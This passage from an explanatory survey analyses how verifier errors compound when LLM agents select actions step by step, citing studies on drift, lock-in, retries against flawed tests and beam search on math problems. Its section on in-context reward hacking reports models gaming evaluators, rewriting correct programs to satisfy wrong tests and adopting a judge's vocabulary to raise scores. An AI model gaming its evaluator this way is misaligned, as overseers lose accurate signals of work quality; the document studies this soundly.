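Errors can grow faster if developers repeat the process. Approximate policy iteration estimates the values of the current policy, builds a new policy that prefers the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats from there. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) restates a standard bound for this case, in which the factor 2γ/(1−γ) becomes 2γ/(1−γ)². For γ = 0.98, the bound rises from 98ε to 4,900ε. A similar bound could apply to a developer who trains the generator on selected runs, refits the verifier and repeats. An agent that selects at every turn with a fixed generator and verifier does only one round of improvement, however many turns it takes, so the larger factor doesn't apply to it.

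### Scattered errors stop cancelling

Random errors usually cancel in part when there are many of them. If a verifier scores 50 actions that it did not help choose, and each score has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the total error is typically about 7 in either direction. When the verifier's scores decide which action is chosen at each of 50 turns, the errors cancel less, because the winner's curse applies at every turn and the chosen actions' scores are mostly too high.

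In the bell-curve model from the last section, with eight candidates and errors as large as the differences in true quality (s = 1), each selection gains 1.01 units of quality and 1.01 units of error. If the quality of a run is the sum over its turns, then after 50 turns the chosen actions have gained about 50 units of true quality, and the verifier overrates them by about 50 units. The score is far too high, but the agent has still done much better than it would have without the search.

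With trajectory-level best-of-eight, good and bad actions largely average out over each run, so the eight runs differ by only about √50 times as much as single actions do. Selection then gains about 7 units of quality and 7 of error. In this simple case, turn-level selection has seven times the total exploitation but also seven times the benefit, and the ratio between them doesn't depend on length. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a similar setting, in which the reward is an average over independent steps, and concludes that selecting whole blocks becomes inefficient as they get longer. The paper also warns that language models don't produce independent steps and that real rewards are almost certainly not additive.

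Some errors still cancel, such as an overestimate that all eight candidates share equally. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) contains a finite-horizon version of this idea. It compares a policy that follows the highest estimates with any other policy, by adding up how much the estimates overstate the next step's prospects along each policy's path. The first policy falls short of the other by at most the difference between the two sums, so overestimates that occur equally on both paths cancel. Errors do damage when they are larger along the path the first policy takes, and choosing the highest estimate tends to favour such errors.

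### A slight preference over a long output

A verifier's errors can change which correct outputs the search produces, even when every output is correct. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a small example in which a generator writes a string of letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time. A string is valid if it contains no c, and the aim is to sample valid strings evenly, so a and b should be equally common. The verifier estimates the chance that an unfinished string will end up valid. Its only error is to overrate a string by a factor of 1 + ε if the latest letter is a.

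This example uses a gentler selection rule than best-of-n, picking each letter with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the verifier's estimate. It never picks c, whose estimate is zero, and it picks a with probability (1+ε)/(2+ε). This is 50% when ε = 0 and 52.4% when ε = 0.1.

After 400 letters, the string contains about 209.5 a's on average instead of 200. The standard deviation for a fair choice is 10, so the shift is 0.95 standard deviations, and an observer could infer little from a single string. After 10,000 letters, there are 238 extra a's and the standard deviation is 50. The shift is now 4.8 standard deviations, and hardly any string looks evenly sampled. The excess grows in proportion to the length T, while the standard deviation grows as √T, so the shift measured in standard deviations also grows as √T. For a 50-turn agent, it would be only about a third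 of a standard deviation.

But the same verifier would affect best-of-eight very differently. Best-of-eight uses only the order of the scores, so an overestimate of 0.1% has the same effect as one of 10%. It picks a whenever the eight draws include one, so the verifier's tiny preference would produce an a at 96% of steps. Over 50 steps, a string would contain about 48 a's instead of 25, a shift of 6.5 standard deviations. At the same time, the share of valid strings would rise from about one in 600 million to more than 99%.

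Rohatgi and colleagues found a similar pattern with a real language model and a trained verifier. The model had to complete a string of brackets so that every bracket closed correctly, starting from an unusual beginning on which it nearly always failed. They applied best-of-n to each of the 17 tokens and drew 3,000 completions for each setting:

| Candidates per token | Share correct | Different correct completions |
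|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 2.8% | 43 |
| 2 | 38.1% | 109 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 79 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 18 |
| 16 | 96.4% | 3 |
| 32 | 92.6% | 1 |

With 32 candidates per token, the search repeatedly produced the same correct answer. Accuracy also fell slightly beyond eight candidates per token, so this small case shows overoptimization as well. It covers only one starting string and one verifier, but the loss of variety is clear. A user who wants one working script may not mind this. It matters if the final check tests something the verifier doesn't, because the search will keep producing the same kind of work even if that work fails the check.

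In another version of the letters example, Rohatgi and colleagues measure success minus a penalty for moving away from the generator, and the loss grows in direct proportion to length. The verifier's error again favours a, a valid letter, and so makes c less likely. The share of valid strings therefore goes up. The loss comes entirely from the penalty, though a reader who saw only the formula could easily mistake it for a falling success rate.

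### A verifier that is one step late

A verifier can also score past choices accurately without helping to make the next one. In a second example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward is the share of 1s. The verifier gives each string the correct value from one step earlier. Its estimates are never wrong by more than a factor of two, and they always reflect whether the previous choice was good. But it gives 0 and 1 the same score for the next position, so selection has no effect and the output stays at 50% 1s however many steps there are. An accurate verifier would have reached the target of 73%.

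When the verifier can judge a decision only after the next step, the agent loses the whole gain in success rate from sampling, though it does no worse than the generator alone. If a task requires every decision to be right, the missed gains multiply. Rohatgi and colleagues built such a task, in which a decision is hard to judge when the generator makes it and easy to judge one step later. A verifier that has learned only the easy judgements leaves each decision to chance, so the probability of getting ten decisions right is about one in a thousand. An agent's verifier has a similar limitation when it can't detect that a script will crash until the agent has run it. A search that can go back can still use the late information, as the backtracking algorithm in the same paper does.

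### Why consistent verifiers avoid the build-up

Rohatgi and colleagues also identify a kind of verifier, which they call consistent, whose errors don't build up with length. A consistent verifier's value for an unfinished output equals the average of its values after the next step, weighted by how likely the generator is to take each step. For example, if it gives the current string a value of 0.4 and there are two equally likely next letters, the values after those letters must average 0.4, such as 0.3 and 0.5.

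If the verifier is consistent, the gentle selection rule multiplies the probability of each step by the ratio of the verifier's value after the step to its value before. Over a whole output, these ratios multiply. The value after step 10 is also the value before step 11, so it is the numerator of one ratio and the denominator of the next, and it cancels. Every other intermediate value cancels the same way, leaving the verifier's value for the finished output divided by its value at the start. Errors in between don't affect the result, because a consistent verifier is exactly right about some goal, even if that goal isn't quite the intended one.

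The verifier in the letters example is inconsistent. Its values for the next step average 5% more than its value for the current string if that string ends in b, and about 4.5% less if it ends in a. The intermediate values therefore don't cancel exactly at any step.

The guarantees limit the total variation distance from the target distribution, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If every estimate is within a factor κ of the truth, the distance after T steps is at most T·√(2 ln κ) in general and √(2 ln κ) for a consistent verifier, ignoring sampling error. For estimates within 10%, the general bound is uninformative after three steps because it exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, while the bound for a consistent verifier stays at 0.44 for any number of steps.

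A consistent verifier can still have a strong preference, but the preference will show in the values it gives to finished outputs. To favour a at every step as the verifier in the example does, a consistent verifier would have to value a string of 400 a's about 10¹⁶ times as highly as a string of 400 b's. Its values could then not all be within 10% of the truth, and a test on finished strings would reveal the error.

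Developers can get a consistent verifier by training a second policy and using the ratio between its probabilities and the generator's as the score. A verifier trained to predict success directly, like Zainullina and colleagues' critic, isn't guaranteed to be consistent. In Bhandari and colleagues' setup, Kimi-K3 returns the number of its preferred candidate and a short reason but no scores, so there are no values to check for consistency. The guarantee also depends on the gentler selection rule. Best-of-n ignores how much the scores differ, so even a consistent verifier's slight preference can almost determine the choice at every turn.

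## Does carrying choices forward lock errors in?

The calculations so far assumed that the verifier's weaknesses stay the same at every turn. In a real run, each command affects everything that follows, so a mistake at turn 4 can keep doing damage until something undoes it. The total harm depends on how often the agent makes such mistakes and how long each one lasts.

An agent can also retry until a test passes, and if the test is flawed, each retry is another chance for wrong work to pass.

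### Fresh errors and stable biases

A verifier's error is fresh if it is unrelated to its errors at other turns, and stable if it favours the same kind of command every time. Both inflate the scores of the chosen commands because of the winner's curse, but they affect the work differently.

Suppose the verifier's error tips a close choice towards a longer or shorter command at every turn. Over 50 turns, fresh errors typically leave one direction about seven choices ahead of the other, while a stable bias that tips 60% of the choices towards longer commands puts longer commands ten ahead on average. Over 500 turns, these leads grow to about 22 and 100. As in the letters example, the lead from fresh errors grows as √T and the lead from a stable bias grows as T, so a bias that is hard to notice in a short run can dominate a long one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026)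 notes that a stable error is harmless if it adds the same amount to every candidate's score.

Carrying choices forward can make a new error persist. The wrong labels in the data-merging run may have started by chance, but the agent's own test and the verifier later relied on them. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) calls this history error accumulation. Later steps reuse a wrong ID, table or assumption as if it were correct, so the final result can be internally consistent but wrong. As runs get longer, agents also tend to patch the latest problem instead of rechecking their assumptions.

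### Judging states that selection created

Developers often train a verifier on runs from the base policy. Once the verifier starts choosing actions, the agent reaches states that were rare in those runs, a shift called drift, and the verifier may judge those states less well.

Selection can greatly change which situations the agent encounters after only a few turns. Best-of-eight makes an action at most eight times as likely, so three turns can make a particular history up to 512 times as common. A situation that occurred in one training run in a thousand could then occur in about half of all runs, so verifier mistakes that barely affected its average accuracy in training would now matter a great deal. A good verifier also leads the agent to unfamiliar states that are better than the usual ones, so drift isn't always harmful.

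There is little direct evidence of how much drift affects step-by-step selection. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) reports a related case in an artificial task where a model has to produce a hidden sequence. A verifier trained on the base policy's outputs was inaccurate on the outputs of a policy that had learned to score well with that verifier. Training had changed that policy, so the result shows that drift can happen but not how large it is when the generator stays fixed.

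*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The model's scores tracked correctness better on the two sets it had trained on than on the others, so unfamiliar material made it less reliable. The correlation also rose from about 0.37 ten steps before the end of a solution to about 0.5 near the end. The lower correlation at earlier steps is weaker evidence of a fault, because even a perfect verifier can't be sure how an unfinished solution will turn out.

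### When one mistake spoils the rest of the run

The best-known theory of this problem comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that such a program influences its own future inputs, and proved a bound on its loss that grows with the square of the horizon. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound, up to a constant factor, as

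```
loss compared with the expert ≤ min(T, ε·T²)
```

Here each step is worth at most one point, and ε is the chance that the program picks a wrong action in a situation the expert would visit. A wrong action can take the program somewhere that no recording covers, where it may do everything wrong until the end. Over T steps, the program makes about εT such mistakes on average, and each can lose it up to T points.

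Suppose the program makes a mistake at 1% of steps. If a mistake ruins only the step where it happens, the program loses an average of half a point over 50 steps and one point over 100. If every mistake also ruins all the later steps, it loses an average of 10.9 points over 50 steps and 37 over 100.

The bound of 2εT in the last section grows only linearly with T because it assumes the verifier's estimates are within ε of the truth in every state the agent reaches. A verifier that is accurate only in the base policy's usual states doesn't meet that condition. One bad pick could lead to states where its next picks are worse, and the losses could then grow faster than linearly.

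Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the loss need not grow quadratically. They use a recoverability parameter, μ, which is the most loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the program can ask the expert for advice in the situations it reaches, the upper bound on its loss is proportional to μT. This bound grows linearly with T if the expert can always repair a mistake with a small fixed loss, but it is still quadratic if one mistake can ruin everything, because μ is then as large as T.

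They also proved that the loss can grow only linearly without such advice. This requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a program that uses one rule for all steps and can represent the expert's rule. It also requires training with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalizes giving the expert's action a low probability. For experts that act partly at random, quadratic growth can be unavoidable unless something like recoverability holds. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss as a share of the total reward did not grow with the horizon.

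Recoverability is a useful property to look for in an agent's task, even though these theorems are about copying an expert and don't directly apply to a verifier. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe programming over several turns. The model submits a complete program at each turn, so it can in principle replace a bad program with a correct one at the next turn, and the bad one lowers only its own turn's score. The paper adds that real models can't always recover so quickly, particularly after misleading feedback. An agent at a command line usually has less of this protection, because each command starts from whatever files the earlier ones left.

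### Entering and leaving a bad state

A simple model shows how much recovery matters. Suppose a run is always either on track or exploiting, which here means that the agent is building on work that the verifier overrates. At each turn, a run that is on track starts exploiting with probability a, and a run that is exploiting gets back on track with probability r. In the long run, entries and exits balance:

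```
(share of turns on track) × a = (share of turns exploiting) × r

share of turns exploiting = a / (a + r)
```

In the earlier example, 1% of the generator's candidates were exploits that the verifier always ranked first, so a = 0.01 without selection and about 0.08 with best-of-eight.

| Chance of recovery per turn (r) | Average length of an exploit | Long-run share, a = 0.01 | Long-run share, a = 0.08 |
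|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 turns | 2% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10 turns | 9% | 44% |
| 0.02 | 50 turns | 33% | 80% |

An agent that often makes mistakes but recovers quickly can spend less time exploiting than one that seldom makes mistakes but rarely recovers. The 80% in the last row also builds up quickly. A run that starts on track has a 52% chance of exploiting at turn 10 and spends about two thirds of its first 50 turns exploiting.

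The model produces both the quadratic and the linear growth found in imitation learning. Early on, the chance that the run is exploiting at turn t is about a·t, so the number of exploiting turns grows roughly as aT²/2. Once the run is much longer than 1/(a+r) turns, that chance levels off and the total grows in proportion to T. With a = 0.08, 1/(a+r) is about two turns if r = 0.5 and ten turns if r = 0.02. The chance climbs to 100% only if recovery is impossible (r = 0).

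Selection changes r as well as a. Suppose half of the generator's candidates would repair the problem, so that r = 0.5 without selection. If the verifier always ranks a repair first, best-of-eight raises r to 99.6%, and the run spends 7% of its turns exploiting. If the verifier always ranks repairs last, the agent makes one only when all eight candidates are repairs, so r falls to 0.4% and the share of turns spent exploiting rises to 95%. Lock-in is worst when a verifier both overrates bad work and underrates the commands that would fix it. This could easily happen, since a verifier that rates the work as correct would tend to rate a repair as pointless. It may have contributed to the rising critic scores on failed runs, and to the run where a verifier kept choosing the shortcut to the reference solution.

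### Mistakes that stay in the context

The generator can also make recovery harder, because language models tend to continue in the manner of the text they are given. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary with a number for each word. At every turn, a model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong, and measured whether the model made the next addition correctly at turn 100.

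Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Very large models such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history contained no errors but got worse when it contained some, so the length of the history was not their main problem. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully solve this, but removing the earlier turns helped.

Models that reason before they answer didn't show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which may explain the result. Agents built on reasoning models should therefore be less prone to copying their own mistakes. But an agent can't always disregard its earlier work, because a wrong label in a file stays there however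 carefully the model reasons about the next command.

Keeping a failed action in an agent's history can make the agent more likely to repeat it, even with the error message next to it. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models on tool calls and program repair. Among four possible actions, the probability of choosing the one that failed rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after it. About 83% of the effect came from the text of the failed action in the history. Deleting that text made exact repeats more common, because it returned the model to the context that had led to the mistake. Replacing the text with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

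The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the models that people use as agents. But if stronger models have even a mild form of the problem, it would affect all eight candidates at a turn, because they all come from the same history. The verifier would then have fewer real alternatives to choose from.

Some agents also keep notes for later tasks, which lets an error outlast the run. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes how a faulty rule in an agent's memory can shape later runs, from which the agent can then draw a new faulty rule. Deleting the original note would not remove the error. The paper does not claim that errors must grow this way. Wahi gives an example of an exploit that persisted in a prompt. Changing a production system's prompt raised the pass rate on one of a model judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% because the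 system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

### In-context reward hacking

A model can learn to exploit an evaluator within a single conversation, without any training. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The model revises its work in response to the evaluator's feedback, and the scores rise although the work doesn't improve.

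In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds. Another instance of GPT-3.5 scored each draft against a rubric and suggested changes, and human readers graded the drafts with the same rubric. The model's scores rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round.

The shared history seems to have caused much of this. When GPT-3.5 judged each draft without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human grades. The gap between the judge's scores and the human grades was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but it was not statistically significant when one of them saw more than the other. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and the human grades for its later drafts went up. In the same year, a different team led by Alexander Pan found that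 when a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, the tweets also became more toxic.

Chen and colleagues tested stronger models on 184 programming problems. In each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program, up to eight times. A separate set of correct, hidden tests measured the programs' true quality.

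All six models got worse over the run, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Few hard-coded the expected answer. More often, a model reinterpreted the problem and began to solve a different one. GPT-5 tended to change a correct program to satisfy a wrong test, then change it back when a correct test failed, so its accuracy went up and down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it kept improving in runs where all the tests were correct. In the two-state model, both entered the bad state, but GPT-5 had the higher r.

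Training on examples with wrong tests made models more resistant to such tests. The accuracy of a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters fell from 47.0% to 41.4% over the run when it was trained without these examples, but rose by 2.8 points to 50.5% when they were included. This training slightly lowered the model's score on a separate benchmark with correct tests, apparently because the model had become less likely to act on feedback.

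In both experiments, the generator could read the evaluator's feedback, but in turn-level best-of-n it never sees the verifier's scores or reasons. It might still pick up the verifier's preferences from a history of commands that the verifier chose. Neither experiment tested this, so both are only indirect evidence about step-by-step selection.

### Trying again until the tests pass

An agent that writes code will often keep trying until its program passes the tests. If the tests sometimes accept wrong programs, extra attempts can't fix this. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems that each have a limited set of tests and an extended version with many more. They generated at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, used the limited tests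 to accept or reject each program, and used the extended tests to check which accepted programs were correct.

Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability p, correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability f. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an accepted program is correct:

```
P(correct | passes) = p / (p + f·(1 − p))
```

With f = 5% and p = 20%, 20% of attempts are correct and pass, and another 4% are wrong and pass, so 83% of the accepted programs are correct. With p = 1%, 1% of attempts are correct and pass, and almost 5% are wrong and pass, so only 17% of the accepted programs are correct. The tests are equally good in both cases, but the weaker model produces many more wrong programs for each correct one.

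If attempts are independent, a program that passes on the hundredth try is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. More attempts make it more likely that something will pass, but accuracy can't rise above the probability that a passing program is correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling was lower for weaker models. Several of them could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer imposes no such ceiling, and a proof checker comes close to this.

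Stroebl and colleagues also looked for the best number of attempts when a wrong program does harm. They counted a correct program as +1, no program as 0, and an accepted wrong program as a loss of between 0 and 8 points. The best number was often below ten, even though they deducted no points for the attempts themselves. With a loss of 4, it was at most five for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough loss, it was best not to try at all.

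The reason is that problems differ in difficulty. A model solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so the remaining ones are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. With a loss of 4, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. In the example above, the 83% program is just over that threshold and the 17% program is far below it. The false-positive rate rose steeply for some models, such as Llama-3.1-70B, and more slowly for others, such as the Code Llama family, which could benefit from more attempts when the loss was small.

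The ceiling matters more when the agent has to pass several tests in a row. Suppose a task has ten subtasks, and the agent moves on from each one when its tests pass. If 83% of the accepted programs are correct, all ten will be correct only 16% of the time. That is still better than making one attempt at each subtask, which would get all ten right about once in ten million tries. For all ten to be correct 90% of the time, the tests would have to accept only about one in 400 wrong programs, instead of one in 20.

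That calculation assumes that a mistake in one subtask doesn't affect the next. If a faulty first part lowers the success rate on the second from 20% to 1%, the chance that the second accepted part is correct drops from 83% to 17%, even though the tests are just as accurate. The harm from the tests' errors then compounds, since an early false positive makes later ones more likely. Failed attempts that stay in the history could have a similar effect if they make the agent repeat itself.

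### When the environment exposes a bad choice

The environment makes lock-in less likely, because the result of a command gives the agent information that the verifier didn't have when it chose. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia et al., 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites, and found 1,403 errors. The agents recovered without outside help from 54.8% of the errors in a set of browser and desktop tasks, and from 32.8% in a set of website-only tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%, and a similar gap remained when both worked on the same tasks.

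These percentages are shares of all errors, not values of r, but they suggest that r differs between errors. If r were the same for all errors and half of them lasted no more than two steps, the agents would have fixed about 97% within ten steps. But they never fixed 45% of the errors in the first set. Some of these probably came too close to the end of a run to be fixed, but many were probably errors that the agent didn't notice at all.

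Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but only 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. Hard tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the comparison doesn't show how much the recoveries helped.

Agents seem much more likely to recover from an error when it produces a visible signal. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after a lot of trial and error. They did much worse at remembering details and completing every stage of a long job when no error message prompted them. The data-merging run showed the same difference between the crash and the wrong labels.

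Selection can make this split worse, because a verifier that catches obvious faults will let through mainly hidden ones. Even if visible and silent exploits start equally often, the agent soon spends most of its time on silent ones. For example, if each kind starts with probability 0.04 per turn, and the recovery rate r is 0.5 for visible exploits and 0.02 for silent ones, the agent spends 65% of its turns on silent exploits in the long run and less than 3% on visible ones. Fixing every visible exploit after a single turn would lower the total share of turns spent on exploits only from 67.5% to 67.1%. Raising r for silent exploits from 0.02 to 0.04 would lower it to 52%.

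## What happens when step-by-step search is tested on mathematics problems?

An agent's silent errors are hard to study because it is often unclear which command was the first mistake. Errors are easier to trace in mathematics problems because researchers have the right answer to every problem and a solution is only text. They can return to any step, let the generator finish from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. This lets them find the step at which the verifier dropped a solution that could still have worked.

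Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested beam search on mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial solutions, extends each in several ways, and keeps only the extensions that the verifier scores highest. The generators were Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, two small open models. The study used two kinds of verifier, an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer, and a process reward model, which estimates whether the latest step is correct.

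The search drew eight candidate next steps for every partial solution it kept, so to finish with 32 solutions, it chose 32 of 256 candidates at each step. Yu, Li and Wang compared this search with repeated sampling, in which the generator writes the same number of complete solutions with no verifier. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution has the right answer.

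### An early lead that disappears

A search that keeps only one partial solution works just like turn-level best-of-eight. On GSM8K, this search with a process reward model raised the share of problems solved by over 20 percentage points compared with a single attempt without selection. But repeated sampling improved faster as the number of solutions grew. It was ahead of the search at 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at only four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

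The table shows how many percentage points of coverage search was ahead of (+) or behind (−) repeated sampling on MATH with DeepSeekMath. In the "unfamiliar" rows, the training data for the generator and the verifier left out problems at that difficulty level.

| Problems | Outcome model, 1 solution | Outcome model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
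| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Step-by-step search beat repeated sampling in every comparison with one solution but lost in every comparison with 32, even though it drew about eight times as many candidate steps. It generally fell further behind on harder problems and on unfamiliar ones. The process reward models did worse overall, perhaps because their training data was noisy and lacked some labels.

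Coverage is the right measure when a perfect checker can pick out a correct solution at the end, as with computer-checked proofs. It also favours methods that produce varied solutions. Repeated sampling produces 32 independent attempts, while the 32 solutions from a beam search may all descend from the same few early steps and share their mistakes. Some of the loss at 32 solutions could come from this lack of variety. An agent that selects at every turn finishes only one run, so the columns for one solution are closer to its situation.

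### How the search loses a right solution

Yu, Li and Wang then examined where searches failed when the outcome value model kept eight of 64 candidates at each step. They had the generator finish each candidate 4 times on GSM8K and 16 times on MATH, and called a candidate valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77 to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and the problems, the candidates included valid ones but the verifier ranked none of them in its top eight.

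These failures happened most often when few candidates were valid. If only one of the 64 is valid, picking eight at random would drop it 87.5% of the time, so a high share of such failures doesn't show that the verifier is worse than chance.

Another experiment in the study comes closer to testing that. The search drew candidates at random, with somewhat better odds for higher-scoring ones, instead of keeping the top eight. At the most random setting, scores between 0 and 1 would change a candidate's odds by at most about 11%. This nearly random draw still kept a valid candidate more often than the verifier's ranking did, by 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on both sets of unfamiliar problems.

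The ranking could still be better than chance for choosing a single candidate. Suppose the top eight candidates are near-copies of one another, with a 60% chance that all are valid and a 40% chance that all are wrong. Eight unrelated candidates, each with a 20% chance of being valid, would include at least one valid candidate 83% of the time. A search that keeps eight candidates would do better with the unrelated ones, but an agent that can carry out only one command should choose a near-copy, which has a 60% chance of being valid.

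When the search still kept eight candidates but chose them from a larger pool, coverage did not improve and sometimes fell. The same verifier was more useful on finished work, where completing each candidate once and scoring the result raised the rate of keeping a valid candidate by 1.7 to 6.0 points.

Beam search can also drop the right solution when no learned verifier scores the partial solutions. In *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) analysed a version that scores partial solutions by how likely the generator is to write them, and uses a reward model only on finished solutions. They constructed a case in which the right token has a 1-in-C chance at each position. With up to C²/16 samples per partial solution (156 for C = 50), the search loses the right answer at least half the time, because rare wrong tokens crowd it out. Discarding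 tokens that appear too rarely in the samples reduces the number of samples needed to roughly a multiple of C, if the right partial solution is more likely than any other of the same length.

Beam search can drop the best solution even when the scores are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the scores are correct averages over what the generator might write next, but beam search keeps the best solution only if the number of partial solutions it keeps grows exponentially with length. A partial solution that usually leads to poor answers can have a low average score and still be the only route to the best answer.

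### The answer that the search returns

Most users want one answer, so the accuracy of the chosen answer matters more than coverage. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured this accuracy on MATH with Google's PaLM 2. They used the same process reward model to guide beam search and to choose among complete solutions. Beam search was clearly more accurate with small budgets, but often less accurate with larger ones, up to 256 solutions. Search that looked several steps ahead before each choice was generally less accurate than either method for the same computation.

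Their study measured the accuracy of the chosen answer, while Yu, Li and Wang measured coverage, so the two sets of results by difficulty seem to contradict each other. As the budget grew, beam search got worse on easy problems but consistently beat best-of-n on moderately hard ones. On easy problems, almost any method finds a right answer somewhere among 32 solutions, so methods differ little in coverage. The accuracy of the chosen answer can still fall, because the generator is usually right without help and a verifier's biases can only do harm. On harder problems, search can guide the generator to solutions it would rarely find by itself, but it may still cover fewer problems than many independent attempts.

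Cinquin and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between selecting at every step and selecting once. Average accuracy over their 23 problem sets was 72.7% when choosing the best of eight finished solutions, 71.6% when choosing the best of six candidates at every step, and 71.2% when choosing the best of 20 at every step. If small errors compounded strongly, more than tripling the number of candidates at every step should have lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 percentage points. However, the verifier was far from perfect in both cases, since 79.8% of the problems had a right answer among eight attempts.

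One method, greedy best-first search, collapsed to 46.0%. It always extends the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree, so it can keep jumping between branches. It finished fewer solutions than the other methods, which may explain part of the drop.

The same method worked well in Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, who compared several searches with best-of-n:

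| Method | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy | Tokens per MATH problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no verifier | 65.7% | 30.2% | 250 |
| Best-of-n | 81.9% | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Greedy best-first search | 82.4% | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Beam search | 82.8% | 37.8% | 6,500 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 37.4% | 59,000 |

Tree search was slightly ahead throughout, but it used more computation, and a three-point lead on the 500 MATH problems is only 15 problems. Every method with a verifier did much better than a single attempt. These studies are evidence against the idea that step-by-step selection generally ruins a solution. They also give little reason to use the extra computation when it is possible to choose once among finished solutions instead.

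### Exploitation or misranking?

Yu, Li and Wang's results show that verifiers can rank wrong solutions above right ones, but this misranking alone isn't exploitation. The clearest evidence of exploitation would be a feature that keeps appearing in the chosen solutions and raises their scores without making them more accurate. The researchers did not report what the surviving wrong solutions had in common, so it is unclear how much of the misranking was exploitation.

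Some of the errors look like noise. Wang, Song and colleagues used their verifier to score ten correct solutions to each problem and found that the scores varied, especially on harder problems. Such noise can lead a search away from a good solution without favouring any particular kind of bad one.

Snell and colleagues saw more direct signs of exploitation. Some of their searches added repetitive steps with little content, and others produced solutions of only one or two steps. In one example, the solution correctly finds that 40 "daps" equal 42 "baps", then adds several lines such as "And we're done!", which the verifier scores at about 0.9. Those scores are technically reasonable, because the answer is already right and the extra lines don't change it. But choosing such a line is a mistake if the solution still needs another step. Cinquin and colleagues also found that their tree searches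 returned shorter solutions than best-of-n did, although short solutions are not necessarily worse.

*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares verifiers using the same search. It tests three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. At each step, the search kept up to four of 16 partial solutions. With a process reward model as the verifier, accuracy rose by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single attempt. With perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the model, accuracy stayed level for one model and fell by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. Both losses are less than 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance.

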